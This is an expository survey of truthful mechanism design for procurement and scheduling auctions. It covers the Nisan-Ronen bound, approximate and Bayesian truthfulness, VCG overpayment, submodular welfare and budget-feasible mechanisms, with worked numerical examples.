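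Dobzinski and Vondrák's proof uses the list of prices that each bidder faces. In a truthful mechanism, the other bids fix a price for every bundle, and the mechanism must give the bidder the bundle that is most profitable at those prices. They show that a mechanism with a good approximation ratio must have a long and varied list, and they design valuations for which finding the best bundle on it means solving a satisfiability problem. The argument does not apply to threshold mechanisms, where a supplier's costs add up and each node has its own price, so the best choice is easy to find.

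Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings*, found a gap even in a setting close to one private cost per bidder. A setting is *single-crossing* if one can rank each bidder's possible valuations so that a higher-ranked one always gains at least as much from a larger allocation. Monotone rules are then truthful with suitable payments, just as they are for single-minded suppliers. Babaioff and colleagues build an auction of identical units to two such bidders with three properties:

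- A truthful mechanism without a time limit can optimise the seller's objective exactly.
- A polynomial-time algorithm always reaches at least half the optimum.
- No polynomial-time truthful mechanism reaches any fixed fraction of it, unless every problem in the class TFNP is easy. TFNP contains search problems that always have an answer and whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a Nash equilibrium.

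The objective was designed to show that requiring monotonicity can make a fast algorithm perform worse. An allocation scores 2 if it maximises welfare, a few others score 1, and the rest score 0. Finding an allocation that scores 2 can be hard, so the ordinary algorithm sometimes returns one that scores 1, and that makes its choices non-monotone. A fast monotone rule must therefore sometimes score 0.

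No real buyer or seller has such an objective, and the gap disappears when the objective is welfare. The same paper gives a polynomial-time truthful mechanism that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimal welfare in every single-crossing auction of identical units. The mechanism rounds the valuations by an amount that depends on the highest one, and gives the highest bidder a bonus large enough that rounding doesn't reduce the number of units it wins. It is not known whether a natural objective can produce a similar gap.

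*A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (Dobzinski, 2009) gives an earlier, artificial example for bidders with several private values. A seller must allocate every unit between two bidders, somewhat as a buyer in a reverse auction must get every task done. An algorithm that need not be truthful can get as close to the optimum as desired, but no deterministic truthful mechanism that runs in polynomial time guarantees a finite approximation ratio. A randomized mechanism that picks one of the bidders at random and gives it its favourite quantity is truthful and secures at least half the optimal welfare on average.

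### Scheduling: a large loss from truthfulness alone

A buyer may care more about when the work is finished than about what it costs. In *scheduling on unrelated machines*, n machines process a list of tasks. Each machine's owner privately knows how long the machine needs for each task, and the owner's cost is the time the machine spends working. The buyer wants to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes.

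VCG minimises total working time, so it gives each task to its fastest machine. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks, and machine 1 needs 1 hour for each task while every other machine needs 1.01. VCG gives all the tasks to machine 1, which finishes after 10 hours, whereas giving each machine one task would take 1.01 hours. With n machines, VCG can take up to n times the optimal finishing time, and Nisan and Ronen conjectured in 1999 that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better worst-case ratio, even with unlimited computing time. Without the truthfulness requirement, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 2.

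The proven lower bound rose from 2 to 3 over two decades, then to the order of √n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the full bound of n in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. Their proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time, so each task links two machines.

A simple case shows where n comes from. Suppose the mechanism decides each task separately, and machine i gets a task it shares with machine j whenever its time is below θ times j's time. Machine j then gets the task whenever its time is below 1/θ times i's. Since θ and 1/θ add up to at least 2, these factors add up to at least n(n − 1) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for some machine they add up to at least n − 1. Suppose this machine shares one task with each of the others, the others need 1 hour each, and its own times are just below its thresholds. It gets all n − 1 tasks and works for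 almost n − 1 hours, although the others could have finished them in 1 hour by doing one each. One more 1-hour task that only this machine can do brings its total to nearly n hours, while the best schedule still takes 1.

A general mechanism can let one task's allocation depend on the times for other tasks. The machine might then win each task at its threshold when the other tasks take little time, but not win them all when every time is at its threshold. Most of the proof shows that, with enough parallel tasks between each pair of machines, there is a machine and a choice of tasks for which this does not happen. The proof uses only one property of truthful mechanisms, weak monotonicity.

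Randomisation halves the loss but doesn't remove it. Until 2026 the best lower bound for randomised mechanisms was 2 − 1/n, which left room for a constant ratio. In September, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) proved a bound of about 0.086·(n − 1) for a class of universally truthful mechanisms in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*. In November, the same five researchers, with help from generative AI, raised the bound to (n + 1)/2 for every mechanism that is truthful in expectation, in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) proved the same bound that month by a different method in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. The hard instances again have a central machine that shares a task with each of the others. It gets about half of these tasks on average, plus one task of its own, which makes (n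 − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2.

The bound is nearly tight. An older mechanism that is truthful in expectation achieves a ratio of (n + 5)/2, and Anastasiadis and colleagues give a universally truthful one whose ratio is n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n. For ten machines, the best deterministic ratio is 10 and the best ratio in expectation is between 5.5 and 7.5.

Restricting which machines can do each task helps more. If each task can go only to a central machine or to one other machine, different for each task, VCG's ratio equals the number of tasks. Christodoulou and colleagues reduced it to 2 in 2021 by minimising the central machine's total time plus the longest time among the others. Drawing each task as a link between the two machines that can do it makes this case a star. Combining mechanisms for several stars gives a ratio of 4 when the links form a tree and 8 when the network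 is planar.

### How selling auctions compare

When a seller's bidders have XOS valuations, polynomial-time algorithms that need not be truthful come within a constant factor of the optimal allocation. Over two decades, the best ratio for truthful mechanisms improved from order √m, for m items, to (log log m)². *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) lowers it to order log log m with a universally truthful mechanism. For a million items, log log m is about 4.3, using base 2 and ignoring the hidden constant. The mechanism either posts a price for each item or offers all the items as one bundle, and bidders arrive in random order and take what they like. A buyer who posted prices this way could be left with tasks that nobody accepts.

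Deterministic truthful mechanisms have much worse guarantees than randomised ones. The best approximation factors are of order m/log m for general valuations, where an ordinary algorithm reaches √m, and √(m/log m) for XOS valuations (Qiu, 2026, *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*). Known lower bounds don't account for most of this gap. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that requiring truthfulness lowers the welfare that can be guaranteed when bidders can exchange only a polynomial amount of information. For two XOS bidders, an ordinary algorithm secures 3/4 of the optimal welfare, but a truthful mechanism can't secure more than 3/4 − 1/240.

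Qiu proves much larger losses when honesty must be a bidder's best choice whatever its rivals do. The usual definition of truthfulness requires honesty to be best only when the rivals follow some strategy that the rules prescribe for them. The difference matters in auctions with several rounds, where rivals can react to a bidder's early messages, perhaps irrationally or out of spite. Under the stricter definition, a deterministic mechanism with polynomial communication can't beat a ratio of order m/log m for general valuations, and a known mechanism achieves that ratio. For "gross substitutes" valuations, under which a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another, VCG is truthful in the usual sense and needs only polynomial communication, but under the stricter definition the ratio still grows at least as fast as (m/log m)^(1/7).

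## Guarantees when truthfulness is only approximate

When suppliers have several private costs, the known fast truthful mechanisms often have much worse approximation ratios than ordinary algorithms. A buyer can use a better algorithm by giving suppliers a weaker guarantee about honest bidding. The guarantee may be that a lie gains at most a small amount, that suppliers know of no lie that would help them, or that honest bidding gives them the highest profit on average.

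### A cap on what a lie can gain

Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2004), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, study a buyer who needs a fixed number of identical units, such as circuit boards. Each supplier submits a price schedule. For example, a supplier might ask $10 a unit for 5 to 9 units, $8 for 10 to 19 and $7 for 20 to 25, and refuse any other quantity. The unit price can only fall as the quantity grows, and the buyer picks at most one quantity from each schedule. Each supplier has several private costs, so the exactly truthful rounding scheme for single lots doesn't apply.

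Finding the cheapest purchase is NP-hard, but some optimal purchase has at most one supplier away from a breakpoint, a quantity at which its unit price changes. If two suppliers both sell quantities strictly inside a price range, the buyer can move units from the more expensive one to the cheaper one, without raising the cost, until one of them reaches a breakpoint. The algorithm tries every choice of the supplier away from a breakpoint and its price range, and each time solves a knapsack problem in which the others sell at a breakpoint or not at all. It rounds the costs to keep the dynamic programming tables small. With n suppliers and a fixed number of price ranges per schedule, it comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost in about n³/ε steps.

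The rounding unit depends on the bids, so VCG payments don't make the mechanism exactly truthful. They do limit the gain from lying. Supplier i's profit is still A − (B + c), the total found without i minus the total of the chosen purchase with i counted at its true cost. Let C be the lowest possible value of B + c. If i is honest, the algorithm guarantees that B + c is at most (1 + ε)·C. If i lies, B + c is still the cost of a purchase that meets the buyer's needs, so it can't be below C. As long as i's report doesn't affect A, a lie therefore gains at most

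(1 + ε)·C − C = ε·C.

Kothari and colleagues prove the version for selling auctions, where a bidder can gain at most ε/(1 + ε) times the highest achievable total value by misreporting. The same argument works for any approximate algorithm, and the limit can be reached. In the small instance, the greedy algorithm's total cost was 13 and the optimum was 12, and R gained the full difference of 1 by overbidding.

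A can depend slightly on supplier i's report. Kothari and colleagues compute all the payments in little more time than one run of the algorithm. They build one table from the first supplier forwards and another from the last supplier backwards, then join them around the missing supplier. Both tables use a rounding unit computed from everyone's bids, including i's, so i can shift A slightly. This can add about ε times the lowest total without i to i's possible gain from misreporting. A buyer can avoid this by computing each total from scratch without the excluded supplier's bid, but that takes about as many runs as there are winners.

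The cap on a supplier's gain from lying is a share of the total cost of the purchase, while the supplier's profit depends only on its own part. Suppose 100 winners each have a cost of 1, and replacing any of them would raise the total by 0.1. Under exact VCG, each honest winner earns a profit of 0.1. With ε = 1%, the cap is 1, ten times that profit. With five such winners, the cap is 0.05, half the profit. To lower the cap to a tenth of the profit with 100 winners, the buyer needs ε = 0.01%, which takes 100 times as long to run as ε = 1%.

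Kothari and colleagues argue that suppliers who know little about their rivals' bids will rarely find a profitable lie. This is plausible, since a supplier has to predict where the algorithm will go wrong. But the bound is little reassurance when there are many winners. Kothari and colleagues also don't bound how much lies can harm the allocation. One successful lie lowers the social cost, but Nisan and Ronen point out that several lies, each helpful on its own, can together produce a worse result than honesty.

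An honest supplier can also lose money if the algorithm finds a cheaper allocation when that supplier is excluded. In an earlier version of the paper, Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002) suggest a fix that for a buyer amounts to running the algorithm with all suppliers and again without each one, then keeping the cheapest allocation found. Every honest supplier then at least breaks even.

A more useful guarantee would limit the gain from lying relative to the supplier's own profit. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani) defines both an absolute and a relative version. In the absolute version, honesty earns on average at least as much as any lie, minus a fixed amount. In the relative version, it earns at least a fixed fraction, say 90%, of what any lie would earn. The paper achieves the relative version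 for a class of selling problems, but the underlying optimisation must be accurate to about ε⁵/n⁴, where ε is the fraction of profit that honesty may forgo and n is the number of bidders. With ten bidders and ε = 10%, that is one part in a billion, leaving out constants. The proof also relies on the seller being free to leave goods unsold, and a buyer who needs all the work done has no such freedom.

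### When the payments exceed the buyer's value

Kothari and colleagues note that even with exact optimisation, a buyer can lose money under VCG, because the total payment may exceed what the purchase is worth. This can't happen to a seller who has no use for the goods, since no bidder's payment is negative. They illustrate the buyer's risk with three suppliers and a buyer who values the full quantity at 150 and anything less at nothing.

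| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest cost with all suppliers | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest cost without supplier 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Lowest cost without supplier 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest cost without supplier 3 | 70 | 80 |
| Suppliers' profits | 20, 50, 20 | 30, 50, 30 |
| Buyer pays | 140 | 160 |

In both cases the trade creates a surplus of 100. The suppliers' profits come to 90 in the first case and 110 in the second, so in the second the buyer pays 10 more than the goods are worth. The auction therefore suits a buyer only if

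value − lowest cost ≥ the sum of the suppliers' VCG profits.

Letting the buyer cancel whenever this fails would give suppliers a reason to lie. In the second case, supplier 3 would lose its profit of 30 if the buyer cancelled. It could instead underquote for the work it would do alongside supplier 1, so that the lowest cost without supplier 2 appears to be 80. Supplier 2's profit would then fall to 30 and the buyer would pay 140, so the sale would go ahead and supplier 3 would keep its profit of 30.

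A different payment rule wouldn't help either, since no rule that keeps the allocation optimal costs the buyer less than VCG. The buyer must know in advance that competition will be strong enough. This condition doesn't matter to a buyer who needs the work done at any price.

### The second-chance mechanism

In a VCG-based mechanism, a supplier can gain by lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a cheaper allocation. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism therefore lets suppliers openly suggest inputs that might do so. The buyer publishes the algorithm and a time limit. Each supplier reports its costs and may attach an *appeal function*, a program that takes everyone's reported costs and returns different ones to feed into the algorithm. The buyer runs the algorithm on the reported costs and on each appeal function's output. It values the resulting allocations at the reported costs,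 chooses the cheapest, and pays by the VCG formula.

In the small instance with the greedy algorithm, R had to guess whether to bid its true cost of 5 or overbid at 7. Now R can report 5 and attach an appeal that proposes a cost of 7 for R. The buyer can get R, S and T at 13 from the reports or P and Q at 12 from the appeal, so it chooses P and Q. R breaks even instead of losing 1. If P's cost were 9, the appeal would lead to Q, R and S at 15, which is worse than R, S and T at 13, so the buyer would ignore the appeal and R would earn 6. In both cases R does as well as it would with the better of its two bids, without knowing P's cost.

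If all suppliers report honestly, the chosen allocation never costs more than the one the algorithm finds, so the algorithm's approximation ratio still holds. An appeal that finds a cheaper allocation lowers the cost further.

Nisan and Ronen's argument for honesty depends on what a supplier knows, which they describe with a *revision function*. This function lists the situations in which the supplier would change its action if it knew what the others were doing. Suppose the supplier has studied only the algorithm, and not the appeals that rivals might send. It can then write an appeal that computes the lie it would have told for any reports from the others, and gives that lie to the buyer. If the supplier sends this appeal with an honest report, the buyer compares the honest allocation with every allocation the lie would have produced, using the supplier's true costs. The supplier then knows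 of no situation in which another action would have been better. Nisan and Ronen call such an action *feasibly dominant*, and prove that one exists whenever the time limit is long enough for the appeal to run.

Feasible dominance is a weaker guarantee than ordinary truthfulness, under which no better action exists, even one the supplier doesn't know of. Nisan and Ronen compare it to a match between chess programs. Alice's program is feasibly dominant if she knows of no program Bob could enter that would make her wish she had entered a different one. Her program may stop being feasibly dominant after she studies the game further.

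The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who can guess its rivals' appeals, because declaring a false cost might lead one of those appeals to a better allocation. Nisan and Ronen extend the result to suppliers who consider a limited family of rival appeals, but this requires a longer time limit. With no time limit, an appeal that finds the optimum would be dominant, but computing that optimum is the hard problem the buyer wanted to avoid. Nisan and Ronen wrote in 2007 that nobody had tested the method and that experiments should check whether people are honest under it.

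The mechanism can also be expensive. To protect honest suppliers from losses, Nisan and Ronen add the result of running the algorithm without each supplier to the list of candidates, and they use the totals from those runs to compute payments. In the small instance, the run without R finds P and Q. The greedy algorithm's total is 13 when either P or Q is removed and 15 when either S or T is removed. P and Q therefore receive 13 − 6 = 7 each, and S and T receive 15 − 12 = 3 each, although they do no work. The buyer pays 20, compared with 14 under exact VCG. Nisan and Ronen leave the payment properties of their mechanism as an open question.

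### Honesty that pays on average

If everyone knows the probability distributions of the suppliers' costs, the buyer can require only Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which each supplier maximizes its expected profit by reporting its costs truthfully, provided its rivals do too. This condition is weak enough to allow *black-box reductions*, which turn any algorithm into a mechanism just by running it on chosen inputs. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) traces these reductions to Hartline and Lucier's *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009), which treats bidders with one private value each.

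In a version of their method for buying, the buyer calculates each supplier's chance of winning at each cost, averaged over the rivals' possible costs. Honesty can be optimal for a supplier only if this chance never rises with its cost. Suppose a supplier's cost is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6, and the algorithm gives it the chances in the middle column.

| Supplier's cost | Chance of winning | Chance after redrawing |
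| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |

The supplier's chance of winning rises when its reported cost goes from 2 to 4. So whichever of these two costs the supplier reports, the buyer draws one of them at random and gives that to the algorithm. The supplier now wins 65% of the time with either report, and the buyer can pay it using the integral formula for randomised rules.

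The redrawn cost has the same distribution as an honest report, so the other suppliers' average chances of winning don't change, and the buyer can treat each supplier separately. The average social cost doesn't rise either. This supplier's average cost of work falls from (2·0.5 + 4·0.8 + 6·0.2)/3 = 1.80 to 1.70, because some of the work moves from occasions when its cost is 4 to occasions when it is 2. The rivals' average cost doesn't change. With suitable intervals for redrawing, the same holds for any algorithm and any independent cost distributions.

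The buyer has to estimate each bidder's chance of winning by running the algorithm on random inputs, and estimation errors can leave small rises in the curve. Hartline and Lucier remove these rises by occasionally using a different rule, under which a bidder's chance changes with its report in even steps. The resulting mechanism is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible and lowers average welfare by at most ε, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For n bidders, the sampling needs on the order of n⁵/ε⁵ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten bidders and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of 10 billion runs.

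Hartline and Lucier prove their results for welfare, but the reduction also works for social cost. Fu, Lucier and colleagues (2013), in *Cost-Recovering Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, state this as a corollary for a provider who serves some customers and leaves others out. Social cost there is the cost of the service plus the value lost by those left out. Procurement with one private cost per supplier is a special case, if we think of being excused from the job as the service. The suppliers left out of the "service" are then the ones who do the work, and the value they lose is their cost. The average social cost rises by at most ε. (Fu and colleagues also prove that social cost can rise by a logarithmic factor, but only when customers' payments must cover the provider's costs.)

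An additive loss of ε is small only if the algorithm's average social cost is large compared with ε. If no supplier's cost exceeds 1, a loss of ε = 0.2 adds 1% to an average social cost of 20 but 40% to an average of 0.5.

### Suppliers with several private costs

The redrawing method needs costs that can be ordered, and a list of several costs has no natural order. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010) gives a reduction for such lists, but bidders may still gain slightly by lying. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) removes that gain.

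For each supplier, the buyer draws many random cost lists from the supplier's distribution and hides the real list among them. It then draws a second batch from the same distribution as possible inputs to the algorithm. It matches the two batches so that the work resulting from each input has a low average cost under the lists in the first batch, and runs the algorithm on the input matched to the real list. Each input is equally likely to be used, so the algorithm's inputs have the same distribution as honest reports, and rivals see no difference. An exactly optimal matching works like a small VCG mechanism among the lists, so reporting honestly is the supplier's best strategy.

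The buyer can only estimate, by sampling, how well each list does with each input. Dughmi and colleagues show with an example why estimates aren't enough for exact truthfulness. A bidder faces two urns. The first always gives it an outcome worth 2. The second gives an outcome worth 1 slightly more often than one worth 3, so the first urn is better on average. A mechanism that samples from the urns will sometimes choose the second by mistake. The bidder can prevent this by claiming that the outcome worth 3 is worth 0.

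One solution is to pick options at random with probabilities that depend exactly on the true averages, without computing those averages. For averages between 0 and 1, the buyer picks an option uniformly at random, takes one sample from it, and accepts the option with a probability equal to the sampled value. If the buyer doesn't accept, the procedure starts again. Each option then wins with a probability exactly proportional to its average. A refinement of this procedure favours the best options strongly enough to come close to the optimal matching.

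Dughmi and colleagues state their theorem for welfare. It also applies to procurement if we scale the costs to lie between 0 and 1 and define each supplier's value as 1 minus its cost, since maximising the sum of these values minimises social cost. For vertex cover, applying the reduction to the ordinary primal-dual algorithm gives an average social cost of at most twice the average optimum, plus a small additive loss. This is much better than the ratio of order r² log n, the best known truthful guarantee when each firm owns up to r nodes.

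The running time grows with the number of points needed to cover the possible cost lists. At a precision of one tenth, a firm with two private costs needs about 100 points, while a firm with ten needs about 10 billion. The reduction is therefore polynomial only in a sense that becomes less useful as each firm has more private costs.

### Where the average guarantee fails

The reductions don't preserve worst-case ratios. If the buyer redraws a supplier's cost within a range from 0.01 to 10, a supplier whose cost is 0.01 may be treated as if its cost were 10 and lose to a rival who asks for 9. Such errors average out over the distribution, but on that input the buyer spends 900 times the optimum. Hartline and Lucier give an example in which redrawing makes an algorithm lose its worst-case ratio.

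They also show that the method fails for makespan. Redrawing never raises any supplier's average cost, so it never raises the average total cost. But the average makespan also depends on how the machines' loads are correlated, and redrawing can change those correlations and increase the makespan.

The guarantee also depends on everyone having the right distributions. Hartline and Lucier had in mind high-volume markets, such as online advertising, where a seller can estimate them from data. A buyer who holds one large tender has much less data. A supplier who suspects its rivals are overbidding has no assurance that bidding truthfully is still its best choice.

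Hartline and Lucier's reduction also assumes that costs are independent, which is doubtful for hauliers who all buy the same fuel. *Near-Optimal and Robust Mechanism Design for Covering Problems with Correlated Players* (Minooei and Swamy, 2013) allows correlated costs and uses a much more robust notion of truthfulness than the Bayesian one. Its reductions cover procurement auctions for several items and facility location with multi-parameter suppliers. However, they minimise the buyer's expected payment, so they do not bound the social cost.

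## Guarantees when the buyer can buy less or has a fixed budget

The guarantees so far compare costs, which suits a buyer who must have every task done. A buyer who can leave tasks undone, or who has a fixed budget, must also consider what the tasks are worth. The natural measure is then welfare, the buyer's value minus the suppliers' true costs, and a mechanism that approximates the optimal cost well can still approximate the optimal welfare poorly.

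### From cost to welfare

Suppose the four tasks in the small instance are worth 20 to the buyer as a complete set. P and Q cost 12 and give a welfare of 8, while R, S and T cost 13 and give 7. Choosing R, S and T therefore costs 8.3% more than the optimum but gives 12.5% less welfare. If the set is worth 14, the same extra cost of 1 halves the welfare from 2 to 1, and if it is worth 13, the welfare falls from 1 to 0.

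Let C be the optimal social cost and V the buyer's value, so the optimal welfare is V − C. An algorithm with approximation ratio ρ may spend up to (ρ − 1)·C more than the optimum, so it guarantees positive welfare only if V is above ρ·C. For greedy on the small instance, where the ratio is 1.5, V must be above 18. With bundles of 1,000 tasks, the ratio is 7.49, so the tasks must be worth more than 7.49 times their optimal cost.

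If the buyer wants all the tasks or none, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimal welfare unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would have to buy whenever some cover costs less than V, the buyer's value for the full set of tasks, so it would decide whether such a cover exists, which is NP-complete.

### Diminishing returns

The problem looks easier if a partial purchase is worth something. Suppose each of the four tasks is worth 5. Hiring P adds 10 in value if the buyer has hired no one, but only 5 if the buyer has already hired R, because R also does task b. A value function has *diminishing returns*, or is *submodular*, if a supplier never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. Hiring P and Q is still optimal in this example, with a welfare of 8.

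Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a constant fraction of the optimal welfare, as Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, point out. This holds even if all costs are public. Inputs like those in Feige's work on set cover show why. They come in two kinds that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart unless P = NP:

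- In the first kind, some k suppliers cover all the tasks without overlapping.
- In the second kind, the suppliers overlap so much that any βk of them cover at most a fraction of about 1 − e^(−β) of the tasks. For β = 1 that is 63%.

Let the tasks be worth 100 in total, and let any k suppliers cost 90 in total. On inputs of the first kind, the optimal welfare is 10. On inputs of the second kind, the buyer can do no better than hire about 0.105k suppliers, who cover a tenth of the tasks at a cost of 9.48, for a welfare of 0.52. An algorithm that guaranteed more than 5.2% of the optimum would achieve a welfare above 0.52 on every input of the first kind, and so would distinguish the two kinds. If k suppliers cost 99, the limit is 0.5%. It falls towards zero as the cost of k suppliers approaches the total value of the tasks.

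### A fraction of the value, minus the full cost

Researchers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. If f(O) is the buyer's value for the optimal allocation O, and c(O) its cost, a fast algorithm can find an allocation with

welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e)·f(O) − c(O).

The algorithm's guarantee subtracts the full cost of the optimal allocation from only 63% of its value. When the optimal allocation is worth 20 and costs 12, the guarantee is only 0.64, although the optimal welfare is 8. The guarantee is positive only if the value exceeds the cost by more than 58%. If the value is ten times the cost, the guarantee is 59% of the optimal welfare.

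The *distorted greedy* algorithm achieves this. It runs for n rounds, where n is the number of suppliers. In round k it scores each supplier by the value that supplier would add, multiplied by (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), minus its bid, and it hires the top scorer if the score is positive. The multiplier starts near 0.37 and rises to 1, so early on the algorithm hires only suppliers whose bids are well below the value they add.

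*Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* proves that the same algorithm also guarantees

(1 − e^(−β))·f(O) − β·c(O)

for every β between 0 and 1 at once, apart from an error that becomes negligible in large auctions. In a large auction with a value of 20 and a cost of 12, the best choice is β = 0.51, which raises the guarantee from 0.64 to 1.87. With a value of 100 and a cost of 90 the guarantee is 0.52, exactly the limit that the hard inputs impose.

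### Turning the algorithms into truthful auctions

The same paper gives a recipe for making such algorithms truthful when each supplier has one private cost. It covers algorithms that repeatedly hire the supplier with the highest positive score, under three conditions:

1. A supplier can't raise its score by bidding higher.
2. A supplier who asks for more than the value it would add gets a negative score.
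3. A supplier's score doesn't depend on the other suppliers' bids.

The buyer pays each winner its critical payment, which it finds by rerunning the algorithm without that winner, as in greedy set cover. Suppliers then bid their true costs, so the mechanism keeps the algorithm's welfare guarantee.

The simplest scoring rule is the value a seller adds minus its bid. If each task is worth 5, R scores 5, P and Q score 4, and S and T score 1. The buyer hires R first, then S and T, who each still add 5 and bid 4. The welfare is 7. R receives 6, because P would otherwise have been hired first with a score of 4. S and T each receive 5, the full value of their tasks. The buyer pays 16, compared with 18 under greedy set cover, where S and T each received 6 because the buyer had to buy their tasks.

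The second condition and diminishing returns together ensure that the buyer never pays more than the purchase is worth. VCG also has this property here, because it pays each winner at most the value the buyer would lose by dropping that winner without a replacement, and with diminishing returns those amounts add up to no more than the total value. In the setting of Kothari and colleagues, the buyer could lose money under VCG, but that buyer had no use for less than the full quantity, which violates diminishing returns.

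The guarantee can also be empty. *Cost-scaled greedy* scores a supplier by the value it adds minus twice its bid, and guarantees half the optimal value minus the full cost. But it also works when suppliers arrive one at a time, because the buyer can offer each one half the value it would add. In the instance, P and Q would refuse an offer of 5, R would only just accept 5, and S and T would refuse 2.50.

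The paper reports tests of these mechanisms on random instances built from a network of votes among Wikipedia users, with 100 to 4,000 suppliers. Among the fast algorithms, the rule of value minus bid gave the highest welfare, and distorted greedy, which has the best proven guarantee, gave the lowest. A descending auction that solved for the exact optimum at every step beat the other auctions on instances small enough to run it, although the paper proves that it can do arbitrarily badly on contrived inputs. Exact optimisation was too slow on larger instances, so the ranking there covers only approximate methods.

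### Payments that must fit a budget

Many buyers have a fixed budget and want to get the most value from it. Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, asked for truthful mechanisms whose total payments never exceed a budget B, whatever the suppliers bid. Such a mechanism is *budget-feasible*. The usual benchmark is the most valuable set of suppliers whose true *costs* fit the budget. This benchmark is demanding because a buyer could reach it only by knowing every cost and paying no supplier a profit. In this literature, a ratio of 2 means that the mechanism always obtains at least half of the benchmark's value.

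VCG payments can exceed the budget. In Singer's example, there are n suppliers of equal value. One has a cost equal to the whole budget, and the others have tiny costs. VCG hires the n − 1 cheap suppliers and pays each the whole budget, because each could have bid nearly that much and still won.

If the buyer needs a complete set of tasks, no truthful mechanism that stays within the budget has a finite ratio. Suppose the budget is 20, P and Q each cost 1, and R, S and T each cost 20. P and Q are the only cover within the budget, so a mechanism with a finite ratio must hire them. It must still hire them if P's cost rises to 19, so P's critical payment is at least 19. The same is true of Q, so the mechanism must pay at least 38, which exceeds the budget. Budget-feasible mechanisms therefore help only buyers who get some value from part of the work.

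### The proportional-share rule

Singer's basic rule applies when the buyer's values add up, so that each supplier i is worth a fixed public amount v(i):

1. Rank the suppliers by bid per unit of value, lowest first.
2. Go down the list and hire each supplier whose bid per unit of value is at most B divided by the total value of everyone hired so far, itself included.
3. Stop at the first supplier who fails this test.
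4. Pay all winners the same price per unit of value, which is either B divided by the winners' total value or the bid per unit of value of the supplier who failed, whichever is lower.

Here is a run with a budget of 60.

| Supplier | Value | Cost | Cost per unit of value | Budget per unit of value so far | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 27 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 9 |
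| 3 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.75 | not hired |

The buyer could afford 1.00 per unit of value for the three winners, but supplier 4 failed at 0.90, so the price is 0.90. The buyer pays 54 for a value of 60. If the buyer had known the costs, it could have hired all four for 48 and obtained a value of 80.

The mechanism needs the lower price in step 4 to be truthful. If the buyer paid 1.00 per unit, supplier 4 could bid 15 instead of its true cost of 18, take supplier 3's place and receive 20, for a profit of 2. At 0.90 per unit, every winner receives exactly its critical payment.

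When all suppliers are equally valuable, the rule hires at least half as many as the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark hires ℓ suppliers. The more expensive half of them cost at most the budget B in total, so the cheapest supplier in that half costs at most 2B/ℓ. The budget is therefore enough to hire that supplier and every cheaper one.

No deterministic truthful mechanism can do better, even with unlimited computing time. If the budget is 100 and every supplier costs 51, the mechanism must hire someone, say supplier 1. If supplier 1's cost falls to 1, it still wins, and its critical payment is still at least 51. The remaining 49 is not enough to hire anyone else, although supplier 1 and a second supplier would now cost only 52 together.

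### The best ratios

When suppliers have unequal values, the proportional-share rule can miss a single very valuable one. If the budget is 60, one supplier is worth 1 and costs 0.10, and another is worth 100 and costs 60, the rule selects the first and rejects the second. Later mechanisms guard against this by treating the most valuable supplier separately.

The mechanisms in *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) work in two stages. They first discard the suppliers with the lowest value per unit of cost, until a single price per unit of value would cover the remaining suppliers' costs and let the buyer afford all of them except the most valuable. In the run above, this keeps all four suppliers. The buyer then makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, either drawing the prices at random or adjusting them as suppliers accept and refuse. Random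 prices give a ratio of 2, which is the best possible. Adjusting the prices is deterministic and gives a ratio of 3, and no deterministic mechanism can get below 1 + √2, about 2.41.

Both ratios also hold against a stronger benchmark, the *fractional optimum*, in which the buyer may hire part of one supplier to use up the budget. This benchmark is easier to compute than the ordinary one, and at most twice as large if no supplier costs more than the budget.

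| Buyer's value | Mechanism | Best known ratio | Proven limit | Benchmark for the best ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | randomised | 2 | 2 | fractional optimum |
| Additive | deterministic | 3 | 2.41 | fractional optimum |
| Additive, every cost tiny relative to the budget | randomised or deterministic | 1.58 | 1.58 | fractional optimum |
| Diminishing returns | deterministic | 3.798 | 2.41 | best set of whole suppliers |

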